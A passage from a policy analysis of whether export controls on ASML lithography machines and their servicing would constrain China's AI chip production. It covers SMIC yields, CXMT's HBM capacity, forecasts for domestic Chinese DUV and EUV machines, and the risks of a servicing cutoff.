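The size of the dies may account for much of this disagreement. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950, and Epoch thinks it did so to improve yield. For illustration, Epoch supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. Under the e^(−AD) approximation, the same density of defects gives these results:

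| Die size | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone) | 70% | not needed here |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | about 50 |
| 665 mm² (910C) | 18% | about 14 |

SMIC gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies. TechInsights could therefore be right that N+3 is poor for very large dies, and Huawei could still build AI chips with it. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered whether smaller dies and advanced packaging could offset the limits of SMIC's process. TechInsights' objection is also partly commercial, and a government that wants domestic chips may accept costs that a private buyer would not.

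Whether lithography or memory is the limit depends on the Ascend 950's yield, for which neither TechInsights nor Epoch gives a measured figure. At a 35 percent yield, SMIC has plenty of wafers. At 10 percent, Epoch's 1.5 million Ascends would use about 250,000 wafers, nearly all that Grunewald allots to Huawei's AI chips. The supply of logic dies would also be tight if only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity can run N+3.

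### When lithography could become the limit

CXMT also depends on immersion DUV machines, but its present trouble with HBM has little to do with a shortage of them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM, because ordinary memory was more profitable during a worldwide shortage. They expect government pressure to raise HBM production to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

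CXMT can achieve much of this increase by converting existing lines, which depends more on tools for drilling and stacking dies than on lithography. If CXMT also raised its HBM3E yield from 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent, it would get almost three times as much usable memory from the same wafers.

Lithography matters more to CXMT over a longer period. Wang and colleagues expect the company's total capacity to grow from about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 500,000 at the end of 2028. Without new lithography machines, CXMT would have to divert more wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Losing servicing could hurt sooner, but HBM would take up less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2026. The company could therefore protect HBM production by cutting other products, and Beijing would probably insist that it do so.

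China's supply of logic chips is growing too. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its two newest 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. TrendForce reports that several Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China are preparing for advanced production.

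Demand for logic will also grow, because Huawei will need more silicon in each chip. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over Ascends with Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is about 200 times as large. By 2028, the first factor falls to 11 and the second rises to 9, which reduces the overall advantage to about 100 times. At that point, weak chips hold Huawei back nearly as much as scarce memory does, and they become a greater constraint in later years.

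Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain came only from making the chips larger, each would need more than three times as much silicon. Epoch AI warns that pairing more computing power with each gigabyte of memory could make SMIC's wafer supply the bottleneck instead of memory. It also calls its forecasts upper bounds because logic or packaging could run short first.

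Epoch expects China to make enough HBM for a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Each H100-equivalent takes about four Ascend 950 dies, so at the yields in the worked example, a million would need around 7,600 wafers a month. If Huawei's AI chips still got 37.5 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers, that would be about 30,000 a month. On this rough calculation, memory would remain the tighter limit.

If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output would rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei may also not have enough logic dies, since those chips would need about 83,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire expected advanced capacity for 2027.

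In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents without relying on smuggling. Even with SMIC's denser next process, that would take roughly 75,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone. Better yields or more efficient designs could reduce the number by a third or more, but Chinese fabs would still have to devote far more wafers to AI than they do now. A shortage of lithography machines would then limit output directly.

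A ban on new machines would therefore reduce China's AI chip output only slightly before 2028 but could reduce it greatly by 2030. The later reduction depends on CXMT and other Chinese memory makers meeting their targets. If they fall well short, SMIC will still have more logic dies than Huawei can use.

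## Whether a ban on sales and servicing would hold

A sales ban would affect China's AI chip output most around 2030, so its value depends on whether Chinese toolmakers can supply their own machines by then. A ban on servicing could work sooner, unless Chinese engineers learn to maintain ASML's machines themselves.

### When China could make its own machines

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project published *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, one of the few detailed public forecasts, which it wrote with The Substrate. Grunewald, Heim and Khan gave feedback. The paper predicts when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial production, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and at 5 nm for EUV. Both of its methods assume that China will need as long as ASML and its customers did.

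The industry-level method measures how long the technology took to mature worldwide and adds that time to the start of China's own effort. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines in 2018. SMEE, historically China's leading lithography company, dates from 2002. The earliest date for China is therefore:

2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032

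The forecast gets its latest date, 2038, by counting from the first krypton fluoride machine, an early kind of DUV tool. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. SMEE sold its first in 2011, so the forecast adds 27 years to that.

The product-level method matches China's best machine to the closest ASML machine, then adds the time ASML took to advance from there. In 2025 Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei, had a 28 nm prototype that the AI Futures Project compares to ASML's machines of 2007. In 2015, eight years after those machines, ASML had the NXT:1980Di, which can do 7 nm work. TSMC began 7 nm production three years later.

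The industry took 23 years to bring EUV from a research consortium, founded in 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's effort began either in 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei and others started serious work. A Chinese EUV prototype from 2025 resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

| Chinese machines in large-scale use | Method | Earliest | Latest |
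|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Industry-level | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Product-level | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Industry-level | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Product-level | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

For immersion DUV, both methods centre on about 2035. But both rely on ASML's history and the same TSMC milestone, so both would be wrong if China's path differs from ASML's. The starting year also matters a lot. China relaunched its lithography programme in 2008, and counting 30 years from then gives 2038 instead of 2032.

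The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point and lists reasons why China might be faster. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML. Hackers have broken into ASML several times, and people in the Chinese EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The state is also paying for development that ASML's suppliers had to justify commercially. But Chinese chipmakers and parts suppliers have less experience than the companies ASML worked with.

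AI could also speed up the work by writing the machines' software and replacing some physical experiments with simulation. ASML's engineers had nothing comparable, and the dates in the table don't account for it. If China's advantages together halved the time ASML needed, the product-level method would give 2029 to 2031 for 7 nm immersion machines, and a sales ban would begin to lose its effect at about the time it was supposed to matter most.

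### The machines from Shanghai

In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company plans to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first ones.

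These reports depend on a few anonymous sources. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production. The term "mass production" also overstates an output of five machines. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, Tom's Hardware reports, and China bought 90 in 2024.

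A company can build a working immersion machine many years before chipmakers can use it to make 7 nm chips in quantity. The light and the lens may already be good enough, since ASML's older and newer immersion models have the same resolution. But a 28 nm-class pattern needs only one exposure, whereas 7 nm chips need multipatterning, which requires precise overlay. The machine has to achieve that overlay consistently, at high speed and with few breakdowns. All About Industries, a trade publication, says the available information doesn't show whether Aishengna's machines can do this.

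| Milestone | ASML and its customers | China |
|---|---|---|
| First immersion machine | 2004 | Prototype by 2025 |
| Production machine for 28 nm-class chips | 2009 | 2026 or 2027, if Aishengna's machines pass testing |
| Machine capable of 7 nm | 2015 | 2033, by the product-level method |
| Commercial production at 7 nm | 2018 | 2036, by the product-level method |

The news from Shanghai changes the forecast less than the headlines suggest, because the AI Futures Project already expected China to have a machine similar to ASML's 2009 model in 2027. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are that good, China is a year ahead of this schedule, and the forecast range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

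But a 28 nm machine could help China's AI chip production before then. Many layers of a 7 nm chip are coarse enough to print in one exposure. If Chinese machines printed those layers, along with some older kinds of chip, SMIC could keep more of its ASML machines for the finest layers.

The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. That forecast doesn't refer to 7 nm, so it is compatible with a date in the 2030s for large-scale 7 nm production. UBS bases its view on patents for light sources and lasers, which indicate how advanced the research is but not how reliably a machine runs in a factory.

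UBS expects no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, said in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a single demonstration machine was possible but high-volume manufacturing within ten years was unlikely. China's existing prototype can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

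Some people in the industry expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Nvidia's chief executive also expects advanced Chinese lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in the debate over export controls. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before commercial production began, so China could have such machines by 2030 and still be years from commercial production.

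RAND, a US research organisation, has tested whether experts or a crowd of public forecasters predict such developments better. In late 2024 it asked the crowd whether a Chinese organisation would, before 2026, produce immersion machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's best model. The crowd's final forecast was 37 percent (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024). Its 45 percent forecast for high-volume EUV machines before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024) looks much too high beside the other forecasts.

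RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see each other's reasoning and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, which has the same title, the experts were slightly more accurate and the two groups named similar factors. Only the immersion question has reached its deadline, so the result is weak evidence of which group will be more accurate on EUV.

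### Running the machines without ASML

The US has pressed the Netherlands before to end ASML's maintenance work in China (Fortune, 2024). Without that work, parts would wear out and the machines' alignment would drift, which would probably damage 7 nm production first. A fab could compensate for a while by running the machine slowly and reworking wafers, as Chinese fabs already do to improve overlay, or it could move the machine to coarser work. If an essential part failed and nobody in China could replace it, the machine would stop.

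There is little engineering evidence on how fast the machines would degrade. CNAS's estimate of significant degradation within a year is plausible for machines that need full-time ASML staff on site. Checking it would require data on how long each part lasts and how many spares Chinese fabs hold. The fabs could also stockpile more spares during the months that the MATCH Act gives allies to respond.

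China has already lost some foreign servicing without a collapse in production. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, yet SMIC has kept expanding its 7 nm lines. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, TrendForce reports. But Chinese companies were already selling etching and deposition tools, so they had parts and trained engineers to offer, and they have far fewer of both for lithography.

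China could also repair some machines with parts from others, and making AI chips requires only a small share of the fleet. Fedasiuk and Torres calculated that 90 machines could process several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. If "several million" means three million, each machine processes about 33,000 a year. The Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 require about 84,000 wafers, which would occupy three machines, or about ten if real machines managed only a quarter of that rate. The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein estimates that the Chinese fleet has 350 machines.

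This rough calculation favours China in some ways. SMIC uses newer scanners for its 7 nm lines, and parts from older models may not fit them. CXMT also needs machines for HBM, and if SMIC's yield on AI dies is very low, Huawei would need several times as many wafers. Still, Beijing could give AI chips priority for spare parts and skilled engineers. Makers of phone and car chips might then bear most of the shortage, at least in the first years.

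Some parts would probably still get through a ban. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies hide their affiliations to get around restrictions on particular firms. The MATCH Act restricts servicing only at the companies it names and other advanced fabs, so ASML could keep supplying parts to the remaining fabs, and some of those could pass the parts on to restricted ones. Fedasiuk and Torres's proposal would make this harder because it ends servicing for every machine above their threshold, whoever owns it.

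### What a cutoff would teach Chinese toolmakers

@lithos_graphein expects Aishengna to take over the fleet if ASML has to leave. The engineer argues that the company could use the machines and their operating data to build the immersion models that China is not allowed to buy, and that "export control laws would become irrelevant."

Some of this danger already exists because China owns these machines and can take them apart. The AI Futures Project cites Reuters reporting that around 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering components for the Chinese EUV project. But a fab that dismantles a machine now loses that machine's production and may lose ASML's help. After a cutoff, the fab would have much less to lose, and its engineers would have to study the machines just to keep them running. The fab would also gain access to the operating data, though the value of that access would depend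 on whether ASML could lock or erase its software before leaving.

A counterargument appeared four months before the engineer's article, after US officials told ASML they suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) accept that access to a machine can speed up learning about its components and reveal some design choices. But they argue that it can't pass on ASML's relationships with suppliers, everything the company has learned from trial and error, or the skill needed to combine and maintain the parts.

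Their argument applies only partly to the immersion fleet. Immersion machines are simpler than EUV machines, and engineers can learn more from hundreds in daily production than from one in a laboratory. A Chinese company that had to maintain them would also gain some of the practical experience that Gilli and colleagues say a captured machine can't provide. Their point about suppliers is harder to answer, because Chinese engineers can measure an ASML lens in great detail and still be unable to make one.

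CNAS worries instead about what Chinese engineers learn from ASML's staff when they service machines in China. But if the fabs can't see the most valuable machine data, as the engineer says, Chinese engineers learn less from continued servicing than CNAS fears, and they could learn more after a cutoff. Neither side has published a measure of how much Chinese toolmakers learn under the current arrangement.

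The downside of a cutoff also depends on what China would achieve without one. If the AI Futures Project is right, China will probably have its own 7 nm-capable machines in the 2030s anyway, and copying ASML's machines would bring that date forward. The engineer thinks the downside would be much greater, because continuing some sales "forever blocks" any Chinese rival from the market.

Nikon is the engineer's main example. Its immersion machines are as good as ASML's, the engineer says, but it can't get them into advanced fabs. ASML had 98.7 percent of the immersion market in 2024, according to figures that the AI Futures Project cites. SMEE's history also supports the argument. It had a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, and a toolmaker without customers gets little of the production experience it needs to improve.

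"Forever" is too strong, though. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and three leading chipmakers are due to receive Aishengna's machines while ASML is still selling in China. Beijing can also pressure Chinese fabs to use domestic machines even when ASML's are better, whereas Japan's government can't make TSMC or Samsung buy from Nikon.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

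ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of rival technology, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. ASML knows the technology well, but it also has a financial reason to oppose the bill, which puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

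China wanted its own lithography machines long before US chip export restrictions reached their present scale. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the Made in China 2025 plan's targets of domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the first target, so state ambition alone did not produce a usable machine on time.

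Controls do seem to have affected where China's chip funding goes. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* agrees that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, but adds that the latest state chip fund gave priority to chipmaking equipment after the US tightened them. The fund has $48 billion to invest, according to the AI Futures Project. Controls have also led Chinese fabs to buy much more from domestic makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

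A countrywide ban on immersion machines could also help Aishengna. TrendForce reports that most of ASML's Chinese demand comes from fabs that make older kinds of logic chip. Those fabs can use a 28 nm machine, but they now have little reason to choose a Chinese one. If they could no longer buy from ASML, Aishengna would gain customers for the machines it can already build and the production experience it needs to work towards 7 nm. A ban limited to advanced fabs would leave most of these customers to ASML, but it would also preserve the loophole that lets machines be moved from making older chips to making AI chips.

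Aishengna could not replace ASML quickly. Its planned output for 2027 is less than a quarter of the number of immersion machines China bought from ASML in 2024. Even if the company doubled production every year after that, it would not reach that number until 2030, and most of its machines might still be unsuitable for the finest layers of an AI chip.
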